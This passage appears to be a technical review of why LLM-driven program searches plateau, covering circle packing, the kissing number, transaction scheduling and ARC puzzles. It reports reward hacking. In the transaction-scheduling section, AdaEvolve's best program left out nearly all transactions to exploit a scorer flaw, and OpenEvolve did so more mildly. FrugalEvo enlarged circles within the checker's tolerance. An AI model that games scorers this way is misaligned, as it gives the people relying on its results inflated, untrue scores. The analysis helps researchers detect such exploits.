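Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they are easier to run in parallel. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since its budget is unknown and probably much higher, and its prompts contained more domain knowledge.

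### The uncertainty inequality

On the uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at 0.3521. The problem concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative:

$$A(f) = \inf\{r > 0 : f(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } |x| \ge r\}$$

If $f$ is symmetric about zero and neither $f$ nor $\hat f$ is positive at zero, the product $A(f)A(\hat f)$ can't fall below a certain constant, whose exact value is unknown. The product for any such function is an upper bound on the constant, so the search is for a function with a small product.

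Nobody can search all functions, so AlphaEvolve's developers used a formulation by the mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger:

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\, e^{-\pi x^2}$$

The $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials. A function of this form is its own Fourier transform. The program chooses three of the four coefficients $\alpha_n$, and the condition $f(0)=0$ fixes the last. Multiplying $f$ by a positive constant doesn't move the points where it changes sign, so the search has only two numbers to find.

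The three mathematicians reached 0.3523 with this formulation. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved it to 0.3521. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes another search system that used the same formulation and matched AlphaEvolve's value to ten decimal places. Its published coefficients are AlphaEvolve's multiplied by about 13.38, so the two systems found the same function.

Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation. They allowed coefficients up to $\alpha_7$ instead of $\alpha_3$, which admits a larger class of functions, and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. For the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Searching in the old formulation had improved the mathematicians' result by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

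A small budget doesn't explain the stop at 0.3521. Searches that run out of money usually end at different values, as they did on most of the nine problems, and improve when they can try more candidates. Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, later gave three methods 5,000 programs each with another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and all three stopped at 0.3521 again. The value changed only when the researchers widened the search space, which changed it for every method at no extra cost. The rescaling may have helped the searches reach 0.3482, but numerical trouble probably didn't cause the earlier stop, because two separate systems reached the same value to ten decimals. This is about as clear as experimental evidence of a search-space limit can be without a proof.

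The new value is not the limit of the problem either. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve describe the function by its double roots, the points where its graph touches zero without crossing. With six double roots the bound was 0.32831, and with twelve it was 0.321591. Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have announced 0.3102 in unpublished work, and the proven lower limit is only 0.2025. Going from six double roots to ten lowered the bound by only about 0.0005, to 0.32784, but the eleventh lowered it to 0.324228. A researcher who tested for a limit by widening the search space a little could easily have stopped at ten and concluded that this formulation, too, could not be improved further.

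Gideoni and colleagues also created ceilings on purpose by adding constraints to the problems. When they allowed no circle a radius above 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines packed circles with a total radius of 2.514, down from about 2.636. When they limited the step function in Erdős's problem to ten steps, all three finished at 0.3824 instead of about 0.381. With the same limit, they reached 0.867 or 0.868 on the second autocorrelation inequality.

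The max–min distance problem, by contrast, has no wider formulation to try. The task is to place 16 points in the plane so as to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. The 32 coordinates can describe every arrangement, so the shared value of 12.88923 may be the best possible, although no one has proved this.

### Agreement at 438 spheres

Two searches can also stop at the same value well below the maximum. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, where each valid arrangement sets a lower bound. Both baselines stopped at 438 in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve stopped at 402, and AlphaEvolve reached 593.

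Someone who had run only the two baselines would have seen both stop at 438 for the same money, as on the uncertainty inequality. But mathematicians had already found an arrangement of 592 spheres before AlphaEvolve, so 438 was far below the limit.

The two baselines may have agreed because they share a model and a prompt. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often write the arrangement out directly and, at least in a first answer, don't extend known constructions, so the same model could produce the same familiar arrangement under either method. Changing the model doesn't remove this risk. OpenEvolve, another open-source system, stopped at 348 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and so did independent sampling in the later experiment with GPT-OSS 20B.

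In that experiment, sequential sampling reached 566 spheres. Both the model and the number of programs had changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. A better model probably isn't the explanation, though, because independent sampling did worse with GPT-OSS than with Gemini, even with more programs. Gideoni and Gal's new method, which builds on high-scoring programs and gives extra weight to those the model was unlikely to write, reached 582. That equals a record that stood for about 40 years, so the model may have rebuilt a known construction.

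Later searches beat AlphaEvolve's 593. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform where AI agents post solutions and build on each other's work. Agents there reached 594 spheres, and the same techniques extended the arrangement to 600 fairly easily. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 share 496 spheres. An agent then searched a larger algebraic space, with a wider choice of exact coordinates, and found an arrangement of 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) also gives the records as rising from 592 to 593 to 604.

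When searches share a model, their agreement on a score is weak evidence of a real limit. It is weaker still when scores are whole numbers, because many different programs can get the same score. The evidence was stronger for the uncertainty inequality, where different systems found the same function, and neither using another model nor trying thousands more programs changed the result.

### Hints in the prompt

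A search can also stall because its prompt leaves out something useful. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known total, a suggestion to put circles at the corners and edges, a warning that a purely hexagonal pattern may fail, and recommendations for particular optimisation routines. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with one that only stated the task and supplied the checker, keeping the starting program and all other settings the same. ShinkaEvolve found the best known bound in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

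With only six runs, the difference could be chance. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would succeed one time in five. A separate experiment by Georgiev and colleagues makes the effect more believable. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid of $q^2$ points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. When they repeated the experiment and told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$, and eventually it matched the full figure. For $q$ near 10,000, $q^{3/2}$ is about a million and $q \log q$ is about 92,000.

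The hint gave AlphaEvolve a target but no method, and it didn't change the search space. The first result was therefore not a real limit. A search budget that seems exhausted can be enough with a different prompt.

Hints can also distort comparisons between methods. If only one system's prompt contains expert advice, that system will seem to need fewer samples even if its search is no better. The same advice can also make other methods perform worse. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to their baselines, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers had written the advice to correct that system's typical mistakes.

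### Limits and larger budgets

The nine-problem comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve beat sequential sampling by 0.00008 in the table, with a value it reached in only one of three runs with the sparse prompt. Another run could easily have reversed the order. All methods also used one model family, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of model matters more on hard problems. A cheap model beat the published bound on an autocorrelation problem, but it never produced the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

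Gideoni and colleagues found similar results under other kinds of budget. MLE-bench consists of past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. On ten of them, with 24 hours per competition, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, and independent sampling did so on two. Both baselines needed an extra step to debug their programs, since a first attempt almost never ran. On ten optimisation tasks from ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per task, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. (The same paper also tests scaffolds for contest mathematics, where noise returns, and a later section covers that experiment.)

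*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which introduces a competing method, disputes how far these results go. It reports that the simple baselines did worse on all three of its own test domains. It also notes that they don't consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on any domain in the original comparison. Gideoni and colleagues claim only that the baselines are competitive, which is a less strict standard.

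Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They spent $20 per problem, more than the roughly $12 spent on circle packing with ShinkaEvolve. They also cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proofs of open theorems and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve. But finding proofs is a different task from improving bounds, and similar performance at a larger budget would not mean that scores had stopped rising. With 5,000 programs per method, Gideoni and Gal's new method matched or beat both baselines on all nine problems. On the kissing number, it found 16 more spheres than sequential sampling and 234 more than independent sampling, so the choice of search method still mattered there.

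## Program search with many short runs or a few long ones

A team with a budget of 8,000 candidate programs can run one search of 8,000 iterations, 40 separate searches of 200, or anything in between. If the proposer learned nothing from one candidate to the next, the choice wouldn't matter, because grouping 8,000 independent draws differently doesn't change the best one. Real searches build on earlier candidates, so a longer run can find better programs. It can also get stuck on one family of programs, and then a fresh start may help when more iterations don't.

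Oved and colleagues measured this trade-off for three search strategies. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations and an archive, AdaEvolve adjusts its search as it goes, and EvoX also rewrites its rule for picking parents. Each strategy ran 40 times on each task for 200 iterations, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote all the programs. Three of the five tasks come from computer systems. PRISM involves scheduling the serving of language models, Cloudcast involves planning cheap data transfers between clouds, and transaction scheduling involves ordering 100 transactions to finish as early as possible. The other two are circle packing and a Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle to make the smallest triangle they form as large as possible.

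### The expected best of k runs

From these logs one can work out what a team would have got, on average, from fewer or shorter runs. Take the best score of each of the $n$ runs at some iteration $t$ and sort these scores from the lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to the highest, $v_{(n)}$. If the team had made only $k$ of the runs, chosen at random, its expected best score would be

$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

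The score $v_{(i)}$ is the best of the $k$ chosen runs exactly when the other $k-1$ all come from the $i-1$ runs ranked below it. That happens in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible choices.

Suppose five runs end at 40, 44, 45, 50 and 61. There are ten ways to choose two of them. The better score is 44 in one pair, 45 in two, 50 in three and 61 in four, so the expected best of two is (44 + 90 + 150 + 244)/10 = 52.8. The expected best is 48.0 for one run, 56.1 for three, 58.8 for four and 61 for all five. Suppose a steadier method ends at 49, 50, 50, 51 and 52. Its expected best is higher with one run, 50.4 to 48.0, but lower with two, 51.1 to 52.8, and nine points lower with five. The ranking changes because taking the best of several runs favors a method whose results vary widely.

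Oved and colleagues did this calculation for every number of runs from 1 to 40 and every length from 1 to 200 iterations. This gives 8,000 combinations for each strategy and task, with no model calls beyond the original runs. The method assumes that a run limited to 40 iterations would have matched the first 40 iterations of a longer one. That assumption fails for a system that plans around its remaining budget.

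The top score's weight in the formula is $k/n$. With 20 runs out of 40, the best run therefore gets half the weight, and with all 40 the expected best is just that run's score. Oved and colleagues also drew their budget curves without each strategy's best run (without the best two on transaction scheduling), and they advise reading those curves only for the trend.

### Where longer runs stopped helping

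Best-so-far scores never fall, so if a smaller grid of runs and iterations already reaches the top score, the rest of the budget added next to nothing. EvoX reached the top score on PRISM with 32 runs of 60 iterations, and AdaEvolve reached it on transaction scheduling with 38 runs of 40 iterations. Both used less than a quarter of the 8,000 proposals, and Oved and colleagues conclude that the budget wasted on longer runs would be better used for more runs. A single run that stops improving at iteration 40 can look finished even though another run would do better.

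These two examples support the conclusion less than they seem to. On PRISM, the average EvoX run scored 26.254 and the best of forty scored 26.256, so more runs hardly helped either. The AdaEvolve result comes from a flaw in the scorer. Cloudcast is a better example, because the average EvoX run scored 1.19 (in thousandths) after all 200 iterations, while the best of the forty had reached 1.82 by iteration 134.

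The best split also depends on the strategy. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best split without running the grid, which took 120,000 proposals for their three strategies and five tasks. They used only one model, so the best splits may differ for a stronger one.

### Rankings that change with the number of runs

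The table gives the average score of one 200-iteration run, followed by the best of all forty. Higher is better on every task.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
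| Heilbronn triangle (hundredths) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with forty. AdaEvolve leads on the Heilbronn problem with one run but falls behind EvoX with forty. Most published comparisons use one to three runs per method, so more runs might reverse the rankings they report.

To see how soon the ranking settles, Oved and colleagues drew 2,000 random resamples of the forty runs and counted how often a partial budget ranked the strategies differently from the full one. Adding runs reduced the disagreement steadily, while adding iterations reduced it only late in the runs. The disagreement is zero at the full budget by construction, so it measures only how closely a partial budget matches the full one. The full-budget ranking itself compares only one program per strategy, the best of forty, so forty new runs might produce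 a different order.

Forty runs may not have reached the limit either. All three strategies finished below 0.0353 on the Heilbronn problem, although a simple sampling baseline with another model had reached 0.0365 for $20.

### A schedule with one transaction in it

AdaEvolve scored 21,277 on transaction scheduling, more than four times any earlier result, because its best program left out most of the transactions. The score is $10^6/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the makespan, the time at which the last transaction finishes. Each evaluation uses three workloads of 100 transactions. The scorer checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it included all 100. AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one transaction per workload, which cut the makespan to 46.

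Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found this trick. OpenEvolve's best program used a milder version, leaving out about 45 transactions in one workload and none in the other two. EvoX came last with forty runs, but its best program was the only one of the three that scheduled every transaction.

The trick also distorts the one-run column. If both of AdaEvolve's exploiting runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last instead of first. The trick probably explains the early peak at 40 iterations too, since a program that schedules a single transaction has almost nothing left to cut. Oved and colleagues kept the official scorer to keep their results comparable with earlier work. They argue that the flaw is a reason to make more runs, because a study with one to three runs would rarely have exposed it.

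### Plateaus that ended after the search procedure changed

The strategies so far worked within limits set by their designers. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite nearly all of its own search procedure while it runs, including how it picks parents, instructs the workers that write candidates, stores findings and checks results. Only the official scorer and the budget of 100 candidate attempts stay fixed. In 21 runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one per task, the agent changed its procedure between 2 and 22 times per run.

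Several long plateaus ended after such a change:

| Task | Attempts without progress | Change before the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Third-order autocorrelation | 41 | Workers received the source code of the strongest other candidates |
| Heilbronn triangle | 35 | Each extension got a time allowance based on its parent's |
| Cleaning-route contest problem | 20 | Selection spread away from a leader that had stopped improving |
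| Circle packing | 17 (gain below 0.0001) | Workers received the best arrangement as numbers |

On circle packing, the agent found why its score had stopped improving. Its best program stopped searching after a set time, so two reruns scored 2.627558 and 2.628678 instead of the recorded 2.628570. The loop saved programs but not the arrangements they found, so each new attempt had to rediscover the best arrangement before it could improve on it. Once the agent gave its workers the 26 centres and radii, the next batch raised the record from 2.6287 to 2.6350. The model and scorer had not changed, so the loop had caused the plateau.

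The other plateaus are harder to interpret, because going 35 attempts without a new best isn't unusual. If the Heilbronn record dated from attempt 40, blind sampling would have a 40/75, or 53%, chance of finding nothing better in the next 35 attempts. An unchanged search might therefore also have found a new best. Ahmed and colleagues say that a record following a revision doesn't establish that the revision caused it, since they ran each task once and often made several changes together. A fairer test would copy the search at the plateau and continue ten copies with the old procedure and ten with the new one.

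Some plateaus lasted until the run ended. On Cloudcast, no later attempt beat the record set at attempt 24, although the agent built tools to look for remaining savings and used twelve attempts to check whether the solution was already optimal. All twelve tied the record.

The score on PRISM looked even more like a real limit. Organon and three rival methods all stopped at 26.256. The agent compared four independently written programs and found identical results on 50 test instances and on 250 others. It also searched for better solutions on some instances and reached the same value to within two parts in a billion. It concluded that the score could not improve and asked its workers for simpler programs instead.

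Yet AdaEvolve reached 26.788 on the same task in the forty-run experiment. Its runs averaged 26.285, so together they exceeded the supposed limit of 26.256 by a total of about 1.16. No run exceeded it by more than 0.532, so at least three must have passed it. If exactly three did, a researcher who ran AdaEvolve three times would have a nearly four-in-five chance of seeing no run pass the limit. Either the agent's check missed better solutions, or the AdaEvolve programs exploited a gap in the scorer that Oved and colleagues' validity checks didn't catch.

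### Ten runs with eight evaluations each

Forty runs of 200 iterations are beyond most budgets. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, made ten runs for every combination of method and task, but capped each run at eight evaluations for prompts and twelve for code. They scored only the final candidate on held-out tasks. The study took 1,750 runs on nine tasks.

Their main comparison was between two ways of spending a small budget. One method rewrote the original prompt or program in every round, which amounts to several independent first attempts. The other rewrote the best version so far. Both showed the proposer four failed examples per round. With GPT-4.1-mini, average held-out accuracy on seven tasks was 63.3% for starting over and 94.6% for building on the best version. Starting over reached only 78.9% even when the proposer received a summary of all the failures.

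So a few steps that build on one version can achieve more than the same number of fresh starts, provided each step adds something lasting. Yang and Shi designed most of their tasks this way, leaving rules out of the starting version that the proposer had to learn from failures. The methods were about equal on two tasks that the model could already do. On two public benchmarks, building on the best version gained 8.8 points, averaged over several kinds of feedback.

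One of the benchmarks, Banking77, asks the model to sort bank customers' questions into categories, and Yang and Shi used 12 of the categories. The starting prompt didn't name them, so a good final prompt had to. In ten runs of the method that built on its best version so far, the final prompts named 6, 11, 4, 11, 7, 9, 4, 4, 0 and 0 of the 12. The last two runs scored zero on all eight evaluations. Their early edits changed only the formatting and didn't raise the score above zero. The loop accepted an edit only if it raised the score, so it kept returning to the original prompt.

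Yang and Shi then added one sentence telling the proposer to copy facts such as exact labels into the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 85.6%, and all ten runs improved in the first round. They wrote the sentence after reading the failed runs, so it suited this problem especially well. On a translation task whose prompt already listed every label, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2%. Without that sentence, a researcher who ran Banking77 only once would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing no improvement at all, even though one more instruction could fix the problem.

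### Iterations, tokens or dollars

The shape of a best-so-far curve also depends on the unit on its horizontal axis, as the coding agents' CPU-hours showed. Oved and colleagues count only proposals, so they leave out any other model calls a strategy makes, for example to revise its own selection rule. The Organon comparison gave every method 100 attempts but didn't count the tokens that Organon's agent used to diagnose its search and repair candidates. Organon's 20.5% lead over EvoX on ten programming-contest tasks therefore came with equal attempts but possibly unequal token use.

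A cap on task attempts can hide a similar difference. Yang and Shi gave their simple loop and GEPA, a popular prompt optimizer, the same maximum number of calls to the model that does the tasks. Even when GEPA stopped as soon as it solved the search tasks, its median token use was 2.2 to 3.4 times the simple loop's. In standard GEPA runs, 2% to 15% of the tokens went to writing new prompts, and nearly all the rest went to testing them. If the scores were plotted against tokens instead of calls, GEPA's curve would stretch to the right and its flat sections would look longer.

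Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, argue for dollars. They score a search by the area under its best-so-far curve,

$$\text{BA-AUC}(B) = \int_0^B q(c)\,dc$$

where $q(c)$ is the best score after spending $c$ dollars on model calls and $B$ is the budget. Suppose two searches start at 40 and have $2 each. One jumps to 60 after $0.20 and stays there, for an area of 8 + 108 = 116. The other stays at 40 until it has spent $1.80 and then reaches 62, for an area of 72 + 12.4 = 84.4. The early riser wins by a wide margin although it finished lower. The measure rewards speed and can favour a search that flattens early, so it is no help in finding a ceiling.

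The FrugalEvo system has an expensive model suggest strategies and a cheap one write the code. On circle packing it reached a score of 2.635996 for $1.68 with two GPT-5.6 models, partly by enlarging circles within the checker's tolerance. Two systems that coordinate many agents, CORAL and SwarmResearch, spent about $50 on average to reach 2.635985 and 2.635996. If scores were plotted against dollars spent, their curves would still be rising long after FrugalEvo's had leveled off at nearly the same score.

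The rival methods ranked differently at the two budgets that Chen and colleagues tried. On circle packing, EvoX had the best average among them with GPT-5.6 Terra and a $2 budget, and AdaEvolve had the best with GLM-5.3 and a $1 budget. The model and the budget changed together and each average covers three runs, so it's impossible to tell whether the model, the budget or chance caused the change.

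Measuring search in dollars has drawbacks too. Providers change their prices and charge less for text they have recently processed, so the same search can produce a different curve a month later. Chen and colleagues also leave out the processor time for running candidates, which is small for circle packing but large for coding agents. Readers can convert between units if researchers publish enough figures. For example, *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the round in which each search on its optimization tasks first reached its best score, along with the average cost per round.

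The budget unit matters most when a researcher switches to a stronger model to test whether the model is the limit. Chen and colleagues ran their system on a signal-filtering task at $2 per run, using either the expensive model or the cheap one for both jobs. The expensive model averaged 0.685 and the cheap one 0.749, possibly because the expensive model's code-writing calls used up money that would have paid for more exploration. With the same dollar budget, a stronger model can score lower because it gets fewer tries, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model was not the limit.

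## ARC puzzles: a plateau that moved when the weights changed

A researcher who suspects that a model has reached its limit can keep the search method and change the model. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) did this in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* with SOAR, a method that retrains a model on the output of its own searches. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to ten pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and asks for the transformed version of a new grid. In one puzzle, a 3×3 pattern becomes a 9×9 grid that holds a copy of the pattern wherever the original had a coloured cell. The benchmark has 400 public puzzles for development and 400 for testing.

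### Searching and retraining

For each puzzle, the model first writes up to 3,000 Python programs independently. It then makes up to 3,000 revisions, each based on an earlier program and the wrong grids it produced. The search favours programs that got more of the examples right, but also tries ones it has rarely revised. The system then groups the programs by their answer to the new grid and submits the two answers with the highest weighted votes, as the benchmark allows. The prompts, the revision step and the vote make up the scaffold, which stays the same throughout.

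Most attempts fail, which leaves few correct programs to learn from, so SOAR also trains on failures. A program that gives the wrong grids for one puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose answers are those grids. Running 6,000 programs on each of 400 puzzles gives 2.4 million pairs of a program and the puzzle it solves. Pourcel and colleagues kept at most 50 pairs per original puzzle, half from the best programs and half from the worst, and added at most 50 successful revisions per puzzle. They then retrained the original model on the mixture and searched again, for four rounds.

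They did this with five models: Qwen-2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, the general-purpose Qwen-2.5 with 72 billion, and Mistral-Large-2 with 123 billion. They then pooled the programs from all models and rounds and retrained each model on a selection. In two final rounds, the models trained on their own attempts at the test puzzles without seeing the answers.

The table gives the share of the 400 test puzzles solved.

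| Model | One attempt | 6,000 independent programs | 3,000 programs, 3,000 revisions | Same search after all retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Qwen 14B | 1.00% | 12.63% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.50% | 12.88% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| Qwen 72B | 1.75% | 18.50% | 25.62% | 44.88% |
| Mistral 123B | 2.50% | 19.75% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

### Two plateaus and a control

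With its original weights, the 7B model's curve flattened after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. The search ended at 6,000, so the flat stretch lasted only about 800 attempts. Scores also flattened as models got larger. Going from 32 to 123 billion weights added one percentage point, or four puzzles, although only the three smallest models belong to the same family.

Pourcel and colleagues checked whether more attempts would have done as much as retraining. They gave the original 7B model 12,600 attempts per puzzle, equivalent to two searches of 6,000 plus the computation used for training. The model retrained once did far better with 6,000. Their formula for training computation counts one pass over the data, but they made three. Correcting this adds only about 300 attempts. A more serious problem is that the main text attributes the result to the test puzzles, while the graph's caption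 attributes it to the development puzzles. The retrained model had trained on correct programs for many of the development puzzles, so part of its lead on them could come from memory.

The test scores avoid that problem, but much of the gain in the table came from other models' work. When the 7B model trained only on its own attempts at the development puzzles, its score on the test puzzles rose from 14.25% to 19.9%. Training on the pooled programs raised it to 33.0%, and the two rounds on the test puzzles raised it to 36.25%. The pool also covered more rounds, so the 13-point gain didn't come purely from borrowing, but SOAR did partly work by passing on to the small model what larger models had found.

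The retrained models levelled off too. Their scores rose by only 1.1 points as model size increased from 32 to 123 billion weights, and gains shrank from round to round. Pourcel and colleagues leave open whether the limits are intrinsic or come from their method. One possible cause is a loss of variety, since the programs for unsolved puzzles became more alike after the first round.

Even a loop that retrains the model's weights can stall because its measurements have stopped being informative, so a flat curve still needs an explanation. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that declares a plateau when several recent gains, each divided by the amount of training data added, all fall below a threshold. The loop then changes what it measures, moving from finer diagnosis to harder examples and then to related tasks.

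### What the SOAR result rules out

A stronger model raises the score under four of the five causes of a plateau, so the rise alone does little to identify the cause. But noise is unlikely to explain a gain of 19 to 23 points, which is at least 76 puzzles. The test was not worn out either, since about three quarters or more of the puzzles were still unsolved when the searches with fixed weights stopped.

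Newer models have solved nearly all puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for the Anthropic model of that name. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI Leaderboard* (2026), which compiles scores, lists 98.5% for three others. These scores are not directly comparable with SOAR's, because the models are newer and the puzzles come from a set that ARC Prize does not publish. But such high scores make it unlikely that faulty or impossible puzzles caused a plateau at 14% or 45%.

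More computation also helped. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computation (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier the same year.

The 7B model's search had therefore stalled well below what the puzzles allow, but two of SOAR's own results suggest that the old weights could do better under a different scaffold. Replacing half of the independent programs with revisions raised the 7B model from 5.63% to 14.25%, with the same weights and the same number of attempts. Someone who had tried only independent programs might have taken the lower figure for the model's limit. Pourcel and colleagues also found that voting often discarded a correct answer. On average, their models scored 9.5 points lower than they would have if a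 puzzle counted as solved whenever any program got it right. Choosing better among programs could recover some of those points without retraining.

A sharper test would store the pooled programs in a library and show the original 7B model the most relevant ones as examples. This would give the old weights much of the information that SOAR trained into the new ones. If the library closed most of the gap, the scaffold caused the plateau. If it barely helped, a limit in the model would be more likely.

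ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a scaffold can change a score when the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with unexplained rules. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at successively higher settings. The gains shrank at each step, as if the model were nearing a limit in the mid-sixties. A second scaffold kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Using that scaffold, the model scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off and between 98.0% and 99.9% at the other settings.

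### Retraining after a scaffold search has stalled

The scaffold never changed in SOAR, so its results don't show what happens when a scaffold search stalls and someone then retrains the model. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) tried this on three tasks in *SIA*, a preprint from the company Hexo Labs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, until the gains stopped, and then switched to updating the model's weights by reinforcement learning.

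| Task (higher is better) | First scaffold | Best after scaffold search | After weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed of a graphics-chip program | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-expression data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

All three scores rose again after the switch, and Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates reach knowledge that no scaffold edit can. Their evidence is too weak to establish this, because they report no run that used the same computation for more scaffold search. The 70.1% on the legal task is also an in-loop score, since the training reward came from running the model's scripts on the test cases.

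The gene-expression result even points away from a model limit. The first retrained version added two lines of code that round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Those lines would have fitted easily into a scaffold. The scaffold search stalled because nothing in the loop had suggested them, and a hint in the prompt might have been enough. The graphics-chip result fits a model limit better, since the scaffold search ended with a program more than ten times slower than the previous best. But it is weak evidence about what a different scaffold search would have found.

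### What a frozen model guarantees

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treat the question in general terms. Let $V(z)$ be the quality of a draft $z$, let $B$ be a ceiling on quality, and let $\eta_t$ be the average improvement in round $t$. The improvements can't add up to more than the room available at the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le B - V(z_0)$$

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero, as they do for any score with a maximum. An agent could keep gaining at least two points every round only if its ceiling kept rising.

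To apply this to real systems, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions, neither of which they have measured. They assume that the model ceiling, $V^*(W)$, exists, and that rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes an agent can reach while its weights stay fixed. If both hold, a system with a frozen model must eventually level off at or below $V^*(W)$. Before then it may level off, jump when it gains a new tool, and level off again, so knowing that the model is frozen doesn't tell us how close any particular plateau is to the final one.

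Their framework separates three things that people often group together as extra effort at run time. Making more attempts samples more of what the model and scaffold can already produce. Adding a tool may expand what they can produce. Retraining, as in SOAR, changes the model and can raise the limit on what it can solve. An auditor who checks only the weights would notice the retraining but miss the new tool.

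Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared two Anthropic models on the same 55 software issues with the same scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed every test on 29% to 38% of the issues, depending on the feedback it received between rounds, and the stronger Claude Sonnet did so on 71% to 75%. The researchers advise upgrading the model before adding more agents. The results support that advice for these issues, but testing each model with only one scaffold can't show the best score either could reach.

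The result about picking the best of several agents' answers is narrower than it first seems. It holds almost by definition for one task, because the best answer comes from one of the agents, but picking answers task by task can raise a benchmark average above any single agent's score. If one agent solves tasks 1 to 30 out of 60 and another solves tasks 21 to 50, each scores 50%, but a checker that recognises correct answers would bring the pair to 83%. The pair still can't exceed $V^*(W)$ if both agents use the same model, because two agents and a checker together form a scaffold.

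Without a reliable checker, a system has to vote, and a vote helps only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents, built from the two Claude models with three kinds of feedback and five repeats. On 23 of the 55 issues, at least half of the agents failed, and on at least one issue all 30 failed. Pourcel and colleagues had more varied models. A vote over the programs of all five retrained models solved 52.0% of the test puzzles, against 45.5% for the best single model, though the vote used five times as many attempts.

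### The proposed experiment

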